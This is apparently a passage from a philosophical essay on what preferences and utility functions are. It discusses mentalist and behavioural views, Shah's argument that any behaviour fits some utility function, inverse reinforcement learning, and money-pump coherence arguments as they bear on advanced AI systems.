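The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose 2012 account Beck summarises, defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks options, and total because it covers everything the chooser considers relevant. It is subjective because it is a state of the chooser. Together with beliefs and constraints, this state causes choices. Suppose a dieter at a party likes the look of a cake and doesn't want to offend the host who baked it. The dieter has several desires, but only one preference between eating and declining, which reflects all of them.

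On this account, nobody chooses against their preferences, given what they believe. Weakness of will makes that hard to accept. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, discuss a dieter who gives in to a craving while knowing that it is a mistake. They argue that if the dieter's utility includes every impulse strong enough to produce an action, it no longer measures what the dieter values. Hausman's definition has a similar problem. The dieter seems to act against their total evaluation if that means a judgement about which option is better, but if it means whatever finally moved the dieter, it is hardly an evaluation. A mentalist can avoid the problem by saying that preferences usually cause choices but that other causes sometimes override them.

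Dietrich and List require less of a preference. They start from functionalism and take a belief to be a state that represents the world to the chooser, and a preference to be a state that motivates its actions. Their argument that such states are real has three premises: the best economic theories of choice contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences, economics is a normal science, and researchers in any normal science provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories cannot be true without. For example, the standard model of particle physics required the Higgs boson to exist long before anyone detected one. The argument does not depend on expected utility theory, because more psychological rivals to that theory also contain preferences.

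The difficulty is in the first premise. An economic model contains a ranking, but the ranking could stand for either a motivating state or the pattern of choices itself. Dietrich and List grant that when a chooser is perfectly consistent and faces no risk, its ranking and its choices correspond one to one. Someone who holds the behavioural interpretation could agree that the ranking is real and say that it refers to the pattern. To rule this out, a mentalist has to show that preferences explain something that patterns of choice can't.

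### Choice as evidence and choice as preference

Gul and Pesendorfer held that choices are both the only evidence for economics and its only subject matter. Dietrich and List show that the first claim doesn't imply the second. Archaeologists have little evidence except pots, tools and ruins, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could similarly rely only on choices but treat them as evidence of something else, as the phrase "revealed preference" suggests. Dietrich and List also see no reason to limit the evidence to choices. Sciences keep finding new ways to observe things, and in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi already counted people's expressions of satisfaction as a second indicator of their utility.

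Their main example is Amartya Sen's polite dinner guest. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. When the large apple is missing, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, but two other explanations do. The guest might have a more complicated preference that concerns both the apple and what else is on the table, or might simply prefer bigger apples and obey a rule of politeness.

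Dietrich and List argue that one explanation can still be right and the other wrong. The two attribute different thought processes to the guest, whose honest answer, if asked, would depend on which is right. The explanations may also predict different choices in situations nobody has observed. A defender of the behavioural interpretation can accept the point about prediction, since Thoma's version already includes the choices a person would make. The two sides disagree about whether there would be anything left to discover about the guest's preferences if two explanations predicted the same choice in every possible situation.

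### The argument from belief

In an example from Thoma, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi, believing that it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded from this that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about her next meal. Hausman and the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg have used cases like this to argue that preferences can't be choices, because what someone chooses also depends on what they believe.

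In *Preferences*, Guala describes two men who go to the same pizzeria, Bella Napoli. Tony prefers another restaurant, Vesuvio, but believes it is closed. Vince prefers Bella Napoli and believes both are open. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences.

A behaviourist can reply by making beliefs part of the circumstances. Someone then prefers avocado to wasabi if they take avocado when they believe those are the options. Guala finds this sensible but self-defeating, because behaviourists wanted to do without psychological states. They can't reduce beliefs to behaviour either, since an observer has to assume something about a person's preferences to infer their beliefs. For example, if Tony walks past the restaurant Vesuvio, he may think it is closed or he may dislike the food.

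Guala's objection works against anyone who wants to remove psychology from economics altogether. Thoma does not want to do this, and she allows beliefs into the description of the options. According to Beck, she proposes that an observer should include a feature in that description whenever believing it to be present or absent would change the choice.

Beck replies that this rule needs an explanation. The obvious one is that a feature changes someone's choice because it matters to them. The rule would then pick out exactly the features that affect the chooser's motives, and Thoma would be relying on information about motives without calling it that.

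This doesn't seem to refute Thoma, because an observer can apply the rule without knowing anyone's motives. To find out whether the colour of the bowl belongs in the description, the observer can change the colour, make sure Sam notices, and see whether she chooses differently. Motives may well explain the result, but the observer doesn't have to assume them. The argument from belief shows that preferences are not just observed choices, but it doesn't rule out Thoma's view that beliefs are mental and preferences are behavioural. Her view is harder to apply to a worm, however, because we would first need evidence about what the worm registers.

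### The argument from causation

Economists often explain choices by citing preferences. But if preferring the vegetarian dish is just choosing it, the explanation is that someone chose the dish because they chose it, and no event causes itself. A defender of this definition can reply, following Vredenburgh, that citing a pattern of choices adds information because it unifies many of them. But a pattern of choices doesn't cause the choices in it, just as a pattern of wet Novembers doesn't cause rain this November.

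Vredenburgh, and before her Carl Craver and Anna Alexandrova, have tried to show that behavioural preferences can be causes by appealing to the interventionist theory of causation. On this theory, roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X alone would change Y. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea. As Independence requires, she also chooses a coin flip that might win her coffee over one that might win her tea. A behaviourist could claim that her first choice causes the second, because she would have taken the tea gamble if she had chosen tea.

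Beck asks what the intervention would involve. If preferences are only choices, it must change the first choice and leave alone whatever produced it. If someone knocked the woman's hand so that it landed on the tea, she would still take the coffee gamble, because whatever inclines her towards coffee would be unaffected. Changing her taste in drinks would change both choices, but then her taste would be the cause. A behaviourist might insist that a knocked hand isn't a choice, and that changing a choice always means changing what lies behind it. Beck answers that this view would be hard to tell apart from functionalism. His objection succeeds, because the claim that one choice causes the other depends on a state that produces them both.

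A more promising reply is that "she prefers coffee" means that she chooses coffee in certain contexts. A change of context can cause a change of choice. Beck accepts this but points out that the contexts would have to include people's expectations. He uses another of Guala's stories, in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give, and he is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did. Tony's regret is evidence that he would give if he expected others to. Beck doubts that a behaviourist can explain why it is evidence.

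The behaviourist can reply that an observer may have learned from other people that those who regret a cancelled fair tend to give when they expect company, and can use this to predict what Tony would do. But the observer would still need to explain why regret and giving go together, and the natural explanation is that a single state causes both. This is a good case for mentalism about people, who show regret, hesitate and talk about their reasons, but a weaker one for mentalism about a chooser that shows us only its choices.

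Beck also gives an example from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Economists explain why a player defects by citing her preferences among the four possible results. She can't choose any of these results directly, because each also depends on what the other player does. A behaviourist could say that she would choose one result over another if offered both. But a choice that she never makes can't cause her to defect. That hypothetical choice helps to explain why she defects only if something about her now is responsible for both the choice and the defection.

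### Guala's dispositions

Guala thinks a preference is a disposition, and that both sides are wrong. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, and we can use this to predict and explain what happens to it without knowing any chemistry. Similarly, a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs. It isn't behaviour, because it depends on beliefs and exists even when the chooser isn't choosing. And it need not be mental, because very different mechanisms can produce the same disposition.

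The mechanism can vary even within one person. In another of Guala's examples, Tony once got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offers him one, he refuses because he feels sick. Later he refuses because he remembers the poisoning and decides not to risk it. Eventually he refuses out of habit. In all three cases, it is correct to say that he prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

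In the main example, Guala compares a car buyer with a university hiring committee. The buyer ranks three cars by comfort, speed and price. Each of the committee's three members ranks three candidates. If the options in both cases are labelled A, B and C, the rankings are the same.

| Ranking, best first | For the car buyer | For the committee |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Comfort | First member |
| C, A, B | Speed | Second member |
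| B, C, A | Price | Third member |

To save effort, the buyer compares two cars at a time and takes the one that wins on more features. The university's rules require the committee to compare two candidates at a time and decide by majority vote. Both end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut, while the committee's comes from a voting rule, even though every member's own ranking is consistent. Presenting the options differently or allowing more time might help the buyer, but Guala notes that the way to fix the committee's problem is to change the rules. Knowing the mechanism can therefore be useful even when it adds nothing to our description of the preferences. The example also shows that, on Guala's view, something can have preferences without a utility function, since no utility function fits a cycle.

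A functionalist could accept nearly all of this, and some functionalists attribute mental states to organisations. Guala replies that doing so would be useful only if a single science of the mind could explain the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, and he thinks such a science is unlikely. He is probably right, but his argument is about which science should explain preferences. It doesn't show that preferences aren't causes, and he himself calls them genuine causal variables. His view is closer to that of Dietrich and List than to Thoma's.

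### Why a representation theorem can't show what is inside a chooser

Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from a chooser's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this derivation can't establish what the chooser believes and values, even if preferences are real states. We could represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. The theorem would still assign Holmes his old probabilities and utilities, which would no longer match his beliefs and desires.

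Under the theorem, only one probability function fits the chooser's preferences if the chooser maximizes expected utility. Other numbers fit if the chooser combines them by a different rule. For example, Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability p with b = 1/(1 − p) − 2. The new numbers keep events in order of likelihood, but they are not probabilities, because a probability of 0.5 becomes 0 and any lower probability becomes negative.

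Two hypothetical programs can each take either a banana (utility 0.7) or a ticket. The ticket gives an apple (utility 1) if some event happens and a cherry (utility 0) if it doesn't. The first program stores p and values the ticket at p, its expected utility. The second stores b and values the ticket at (b + 1)/(b + 2).

| Event that wins the apple | p in the first program | b in the second program | Value of the ticket to both |
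|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A coin lands heads | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No rain tomorrow | 0.25 | −2/3 | 0.25 |

Both programs choose the ticket that pays out for rain over the banana, and choose the banana over the other two tickets. Changing the odds or the prizes would not reveal a difference between the programs, because (b + 1)/(b + 2) equals p for any event that isn't certain.

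One might object that the second program has the same beliefs in different units. According to Meacham and Weisberg, the philosopher Lyle Zynda took this position in 2000, proposing that only the features shared by all the numbers that fit a person's preferences are real. "She thinks rain is more likely than heads" can then be true, but "she thinks rain is much more likely than heads" has no meaning. Meacham and Weisberg object that the size of the difference has effects of its own. People can decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but take longer to decide between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. This objection is convincing for people, but Zynda's view still seems right about the two programs, which differ only in how they store a number.

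With utilities, the alternatives can describe different minds. In the fruit example, the squared utilities, which put the banana at 0.49, fit the same choices as the original ones if the chooser takes the square root of each before averaging. One chooser might like each fruit as much as its squared utility indicates and be wary of gambles, while another might like each as much as its original utility indicates and judge gambles by their average. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assigns the banana a utility of 0.7 for both choosers.

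### Describing choosers and advising them

Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the right interpretation depends on what we use the theory for. The mentalist interpretation is better for describing choosers, but we need the behavioural one when we use the theory to tell people how they should choose.

The two fruit-choosers suggest a reason for this. If utilities are real strengths of liking, the advice to maximize expected utility implies that the wary chooser is making a mistake. But that chooser satisfies all four axioms, so an argument from the axioms can't justify the criticism. On the behavioural interpretation, utilities are whatever numbers represent the chooser's preferences as maximizing expected utility. The axioms then support the advice, because following it requires only satisfying them.

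Meacham and Weisberg think this makes the advice uninteresting, since anyone who has utilities in this sense is already following it. They are right that it adds nothing to the axioms, but it isn't empty, because people do violate the axioms. The stronger advice about real strengths of liking needs an argument other than the theorem.

### Systems that make the same choices

If the mentalist interpretation is correct, two systems could make the same choices in every situation even though only one of them has preferences. Suppose two programs choose between any two of 30 foods. One stores a number for each food and takes the food with the higher number. The other has a table with a separate answer for each of the 435 pairs, copied from the first program's choices. Only the first program contains something that plays the part of a utility function. We can't detect this difference by watching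 the programs choose, but we can by altering them. Changing one number in the first program can change as many as 29 choices and leaves the choices consistent. Changing one entry in the table changes one choice, and creates a cycle unless the two foods were next to each other in the ranking.

Mentalists could disagree about whether the table has preferences. On Hausman's account it has none, because it never evaluates anything. Dietrich and List would have to decide whether 435 separate answers can together play the motivating role. On Guala's account, both programs seem to have the same preferences, because they have the same dispositions. But mentalists can all agree that the programs work differently, and that the choices alone don't show how they come about.

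Experimenters usually can't edit the internal states of an animal or a person, but they can make one outcome less attractive and see which choices change, as psychologists do in devaluation tests, or look for brain activity that tracks the value of the options. Fumagalli (2013), in *The futile search for true utility*, doubts that economists should base decision theory on any notion of utility taken from neuroscience or psychology. Dietrich and List also oppose replacing preferences with brain processes, although they welcome evidence from the brain. If a cat comes into the kitchen because it wants to eat and believes there is food there, its owner can predict that it will go to the living room when the smell of food comes from there instead. This would be far harder to predict from a description of the cat's neurons and muscles. Evidence about mechanism is useful for judging whether a chooser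 has preferences when it shows whether some state inside the chooser responds to changes in the outcomes and adjusts many choices together.

Even then, the chooser might not be an agent. The program with 30 stored numbers has such a state, but it only receives the names of two foods and returns one, so it doesn't represent or change an environment in the way Bradley's definition requires. The hiring committee is more plausibly an agent, because it gathers information about the candidates, evaluates them and acts on the result, even though no utility function fits its preferences.

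## The view that every behaviour fits some utility function

The behavioural and mentalist interpretations disagree about what a utility function is, but both allow that a chooser could lack one. The simplest example is a chooser that takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that whether such a chooser lacks a utility function depends on what an observer counts as an outcome. If an outcome can be a whole history of the world, including everything the chooser did, then any behaviour maximizes some utility function. On this view, we learn nothing about a system by learning that it maximizes some utility function.

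### Shah's construction

A policy is a rule that specifies what a system does in each situation, where a situation is everything that has happened so far, including the system's own past actions. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the system always follows that policy and 0 to every other history. A system that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the maximum, so the policy is optimal for that utility function.

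A robot that twitches left or right three times has eight possible histories. If it goes left, right, left, it perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven. If it had gone right every time, a different function would have fitted its behaviour equally well.

The same method works for a robot that responds to its surroundings. Suppose a light is randomly on or off before each twitch, and the robot goes left when it is on and right when it is off. There are now 64 possible histories, and in eight of them every twitch follows this rule. The robot can't control the light, but its history is certain to be one of those eight.

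*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had already described a similar construction, a reward function that gives a system a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to a chosen set. The condition on the whole history matters because Shah's formula, which gives one point for each action that matches the policy, can go wrong if a system is able to end the process early. A robot whose policy is to switch itself off immediately would earn one point by switching off, but it could earn more by staying on and matching its policy at many later steps. Giving 0 to everything after the first departure from the policy solves this problem.

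Leike and colleagues wanted to show that a suitable reward function exists for any behaviour a user might want. They added that this would not settle practical questions, such as whether a system could learn the function from a reasonable amount of data.

The construction is even less informative about random behaviour. If the robot tosses a coin before each twitch, the construction has to assign utility 1 to both directions. The resulting function fits a robot that goes left nine times in ten just as well as one that goes left half the time.

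This construction is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorem implies that a chooser that violates an axiom has no expected-utility description over a given set of outcomes, but the construction changes that set. In the fruit example, the theorem implied that the chooser would take a 45% chance of an apple over a 60% chance of a banana, with a cherry otherwise in both cases. Suppose it takes the banana lottery instead. We can treat "took the banana lottery and got a cherry" and "took the apple lottery and got a cherry" as different outcomes, then give utility 1 to every outcome of the banana lottery and 0 to every outcome of the apple lottery. The banana lottery then has an expected utility of 1 and the apple lottery 0, which fits the choice. The violation disappears because the two lotteries no longer share a prize.

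### Twitching robots and bottle caps

Shah criticized the argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI system would maximize expected utility, would therefore pursue goals, and would be dangerous if those goals were even slightly wrong. He thought people might well build systems that pursue goals, and denied only that the mathematics implies that intelligent systems must do so.

One of his examples is a robot that just twitches, which we can imagine as motors connected to a random number generator. A robot trying to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply, since a broken robot can't twitch, but the random robot doesn't protect its power supply. If it breaks down at noon, we can give utility 1 to the history in which that happens, and the robot is still a perfect maximizer.

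Ronny Fernandez extended the point to every object in the universe. Any object, even a bottle cap lying in the street, perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. Fernandez compares this kind of theory to blaming whatever happens on a witch who lives down the road, an explanation that fits any event and so cannot predict what will happen. If having a utility function in this sense were enough for agency, bottle caps would be agents.

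Fernandez still thinks Shah missed a connection between utility and goals. He proposes that a system pursues goals if treating it as a utility maximizer is the most efficient way to predict what it does. This is a version of the predictive view of agency, and under it the bottle cap does not count as pursuing goals.

### A utility function for a cyclic chooser

The construction also works on the cyclic chooser if we describe each outcome together with the menu, so that taking A when B is the alternative becomes "A from {A, B}". This gives six outcomes.

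| Menu | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A from {A, B} | B from {A, B} |
| {B, C} | B from {B, C} | C from {B, C} |
| {A, C} | C from {A, C} | A from {A, C} |

The chooser gets 1 every time.

Suppose the chooser is now offered all three options at once. The possible outcomes are "A from {A, B, C}", "B from {A, B, C}" and "C from {A, B, C}". None of these is in the table, so we can give them any numbers, and the function predicts nothing about the new choice. An ordinary utility function that ranked A above B and B above C would predict A.

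The difference grows with the number of options. Ten options form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion patterns of choice. Only about 3.6 million of these, or roughly one in ten million, fit a ranking without ties. If a chooser with such a ranking takes the first option over the second, the second over the third, and so on down to the tenth, these nine choices are enough to predict the other 36. A utility function that depends on the menu can fit all 35 trillion patterns, so even 44 observed choices would not let us predict the last one.

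A menu-based function also has to rank outcomes that nobody could choose between. It assigns numbers to "A from {A, B}" and "A from {A, C}", but no experimenter can offer those two as alternatives, because putting them on one menu would create a different menu. This is awkward for someone who thinks preferences are only patterns of choice, since no possible choice corresponds to that part of the ranking.

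### How finely to describe outcomes

Banning detailed descriptions altogether would be a mistake. In another of Amartya Sen's examples about politeness, a dinner guest would like the only apple in a fruit basket but takes nothing, because it is rude to take the last one. If there were two apples, the guest would take one. These choices conflict if the outcomes are described only as "an apple" and "nothing".

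The obvious solution is to distinguish taking the last apple from taking an apple and leaving another. Unlike a distinction based only on the menu, this one applies to new situations. It suggests that the guest will also leave the last pear, but will eat the last apple when nobody else is there. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the chooser's aims or principles.

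Broome allows finer descriptions of outcomes, but he counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Consideration for the other guests could justify treating the last apple as special. The cyclic chooser, however, remains inconsistent unless there is a reason to care that B was the alternative to A.

Under Broome's requirement, consistency again rules out some behaviour, but we have to decide what it is rational to care about before we can test whether a chooser is consistent. We can often do that for people, but it is much harder to say what would justify a worm in preferring one patch of bacteria to another. Thoma's rule, which includes a feature in the description whenever it would change the choice, needs no such judgement. But a cyclic chooser's choices change with the menu, so her rule seems to allow the menu into the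 description, and the choices then no longer count as a cycle. In animal experiments, it seems better to define the outcomes by some physical measure, such as the type and quantity of food, before looking at the choices.

The same question arises for choices spread over time. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a passenger who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The passenger has paid twice to end up at the starting point, as the victim of a money pump would, but may simply have wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home. The two choices are consistent if the outcome is the whole trip rather than the final location.

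The AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are places, the traveller has cyclic preferences and has wasted $150, but if they are journeys, the traveller may like travelling in a circle.

Ngo shows that defining outcomes as states of the world at a single moment, to avoid this problem, is too restrictive. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and there may be no moment when the state of the world contains enough information to show whether that happened. The restriction doesn't even guarantee that the traveller's choices count as inconsistent, because by the end of the trip the traveller is slightly older and has new memories, so the final state differs slightly from the first.

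Varying the trip would help to show which description fits. If the passenger would refuse to pay for a plane that landed in Paris and immediately turned back, we can reasonably conclude that the stay in Paris was worth the fares. If the traveller would accept a free ride from San Jose back to San Francisco, travelling in a circle probably had no value to them.

### How the claim can be false

The claim that a system maximizes a utility function can be false if the observer decides in advance what counts as an outcome and the system can reach the same outcome in many situations. In the budget experiments, for example, the outcomes were bundles of goods, whatever the prices, so a shopper's choices could violate GARP.

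One of Shah's critics gave the example of *E. coli*, which has to find food with a limited supply of energy. If we define outcomes as amounts of food and remaining energy, we can test whether the bacterium uses its energy efficiently. A bacterium that reliably took the route that used more energy, when another led to the same food, would not be maximizing any function that increases with both food and remaining energy. We could still write down a function that assigns 1 to the route it took, but only by including the route in the outcomes after seeing which one it took.

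Shah conceded that the claim is not vacuous when we know how a system would behave in other circumstances. He didn't think this made the argument he was criticizing work, because that argument assumes only that a system is intelligent and includes no such details about its behaviour.

His concession needs qualifying, because Shah's construction already uses the whole policy, including what the system would do in situations that never arise. If every history counts as a separate outcome, knowing more about hypothetical behaviour can't refute the claim. Restricting what counts as a separate outcome gives the claim content, and knowing how the system behaves across many situations then gives more chances to show that the claim is false.

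A related reply is that many utility functions are too complicated to be useful. To specify the function for a robot that has made a thousand random twitches, we have to list every twitch, so the function is at least as long as the record it is supposed to explain. By contrast, a function that favours temperatures close to 20 degrees is short, and it covers a heating system's behaviour in every kind of weather.

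Complexity also limits which policies anyone can build. After 100 yes-or-no observations there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences, and a policy with an unrelated response to each would need a table far too large to store. Real systems must therefore have policies with shorter descriptions. But a short description need not mention a goal. A random number generator connected to a motor, for example, is easy to describe and build. Shah expected that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually pursue goals, because any function that fits inside a machine has to be fairly simple. However, a machine's behaviour alone would not establish that it contains such a function.

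### Preferences inside the system

Grace offers a different reply, which fits the mentalist interpretation. She thinks a system's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so finding a utility function that fits its behaviour doesn't show that it is coherent.

Grace gives the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The program then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. Some utility function ranks this exact sequence of purchases first. But if the program actually has preferences for saving money and for better memberships, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards. Grace expects such conflicts to create pressure for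 change, at least in systems that can notice and correct them.

Ngo objects that this relies on an account of internal preferences that nobody has provided. Grace suggests that a preference is a tendency to act in ways that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour. Ngo says we need an explanation of what it would mean for a real system to maximize expected utility before we argue about whether advanced systems will do so.

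Ngo compared utility with the health points in computer games. A character dies when its points run out, and one could prove theorems about why it is good to have more of them. Living things also die when they suffer enough damage, but we would not learn how to build an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points could still be very valuable if it helped doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo accepted this, but thought utility would be no better than health points for understanding how a mind works.

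His demand seems fair for people and for large AI systems. We can meet it in simpler cases, such as the program that stores a number for each of 30 foods. It is clear what it means for that program to contain a utility function, but not what it would mean for the bottle cap to contain one.

### Working backwards from behaviour to rewards

Machine learning researchers face a practical version of the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and a system learns to act so that the total is high. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start with the behaviour and look for a reward function that would explain it.

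In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the function that gives zero reward everywhere. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal for that function because all policies earn the same reward. Ng and Russell therefore added a criterion, preferring reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as large a margin as possible. This excludes the zero function, but the researchers chose the criterion themselves and did not derive it from the behaviour.

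Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about a chooser's optimal behaviour doesn't determine its reward function. They offer a solution for a special class of problems, in which the chooser also benefits from keeping its actions somewhat random.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward or doubling them all doesn't change which behaviour is best, as with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Watching the chooser in other environments can remove some of the rest. A robot that always moves right along a corridor might be seeking something at the right-hand end or avoiding something at the left, and an observer could find out which by moving each thing in turn.

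Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a problem that new environments may not solve. People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends on how they plan as well as on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann represent how a person plans as a planner, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both the planner and the reward function. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so the policy alone cannot rule out any reward function.

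The natural response, preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out three explanations that nobody would take seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description of the planner and the reward, and all three explanations are very simple by this measure.

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Produces the person's actual policy, whatever the reward |
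| 1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The middle row is Shah's construction in the form of a reward. All three explanations in the table are simple, in that each is at most slightly longer than the shortest program that describes a planner and reward fitting the person's behaviour. It takes only a little extra code to apply that planner to that reward, which gives the person's policy, and only a little more to turn the policy into any of the three explanations.

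Sensible explanations are probably longer, because they also have to specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers' preferences would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that sensible explanations are longer as a conjecture. They also acknowledge that a program's length depends on the programming language, so someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was very short. Their result applies to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, as most ordinary languages can.

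We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Suppose someone nearly always takes apples but sometimes takes a cherry when tired. We would say that this person likes apples and makes mistakes when tired, but we could also say that they like cherries, are very bad at getting them, and succeed only when tired. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every choice unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program that describes them. Someone trying to help this person would buy apples under the first explanation and cherries under the second.

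For a program that stores numbers, the reversal might only be a change of notation, since flipping the sign of every number and taking the lowest gives the same results as taking the highest of the originals. For a person, though, it seems obvious that one explanation is right and the other wrong. The person may smile when eating an apple, but smiling is also behaviour, and it is evidence of liking only if we assume that people tend to smile at what they like.

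Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others have made a mistake, and neither observing behaviour nor preferring simple explanations could have produced that agreement. Broome's requirement is a similar assumption about which differences between outcomes are worth caring about. An observer who studies an unfamiliar animal or program can rely much less on shared assumptions, and must state what counts as an outcome and what counts as a mistake before its choices can be evidence of a preference.

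## Whether avoiding losses forces a chooser to have a utility function

Once an observer has fixed what counts as an outcome, a chooser's preferences can fail to fit any utility function. Defenders of coherence arguments claim that some series of choices would leave such a chooser worse off by its own preferences, and that a sufficiently capable chooser would not let that happen.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI systems. He claimed to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities, without assuming the axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who published his 2023 essay under the name EJT, believes the claim originated in this paper. The argument's standard form now uses the idea of a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it gives the chooser more of something it cares about and no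 less of anything else. The first premise is that any chooser that can't be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow them. The conclusion is that such systems can be described as maximizing expected utility.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues instead that rationality requires all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. His claim could be true even if no actual person, animal or machine satisfied them.

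### A pump against cyclic preferences

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. His customer pays for only one swap of pizzas, but a seller could charge a cent for each.

| Swap | Topping afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | $1.00 |
| First | Pineapple | $0.99 |
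| Second | Onion | $0.98 |
| Third | Mushroom | $0.97 |

The customer has paid three cents for the original slice. After 100 swaps, the whole dollar would be gone. The example relies on six assumptions:

- The outcomes are toppings and amounts of money, so the customer doesn't value the swapping itself.
- For any given topping, the customer prefers to have more money.
- Each preference between toppings is strong enough to be worth a cent.
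- The preferences stay the same throughout.
- Someone offers the swaps in this order.
- The customer accepts any swap that leads to a preferred slice, without considering earlier or later offers.

Yudkowsky defends the second and third assumptions in footnotes. He says that the cent can stand for the time the customer wastes, and that anyone who finds the preferences too weak can imagine stronger ones.

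The last assumption is more doubtful. Suppose the customer knows that there will be at most three offers, and that the offers will stop if it refuses one. It would accept the third, because it prefers mushroom to onion. Accepting the second would therefore leave it with mushroom, so it refuses and keeps the pineapple. It makes only the first swap, and pays one cent for a topping it prefers.

But looking ahead doesn't always help. Suppose the customer has no pizza, and the seller offers an onion slice for one cent. If the customer declines, it can have a free pineapple slice. If it declines that too, it can choose between free mushroom and free onion. It would choose mushroom at the last step, so it would take the pineapple at the second. At the start, it expects to get free pineapple if it declines, so it pays the cent for onion. If it had declined twice, it could have had the onion for free.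 This is a forcing money pump, in which the chooser's preferences compel every step.

Yudkowsky describes a similar money pump against people who violate Independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the same as the first, except that a coin toss may first cancel the prize. Suppose a switch determines which option the person gets if the coin lands tails, and it is set to the certain million. Before the toss, the person pays a cent to move it to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, they pay another cent to move it back. If it lands heads, they get nothing and have lost the first cent. Either way, they would have done better to leave the switch alone. Again, a person who expected to move the switch back wouldn't pay to move it before the toss.

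Yudkowsky also gives an argument without any trickster. A hospital administrator has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $800,000 to save one life and refuses to pay $400,000 to save another, moving the money would save more lives. If no such move is possible, the administrator's choices fit a constant price per life, apart from complications with options too large for the budget. Yudkowsky notes that the choices might fit any price between $500,000 and $600,000, and that the administrator need not have any price in mind. The argument therefore supports a claim about how the choices can be described, not how the administrator makes them. It also assumes Completeness, because the administrator's goal ranks every result by the number of lives saved.

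### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his examples are only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and refers readers to the mathematical literature for the real theorems. EJT examined the results that people usually cite and found that none establishes the first premise.

| Result | Subject | Why it doesn't establish the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms | They don't mention losses |
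| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief | It doesn't mention losses or preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | Bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | Policies that no other policy dominates | It assumes Completeness and Transitivity |

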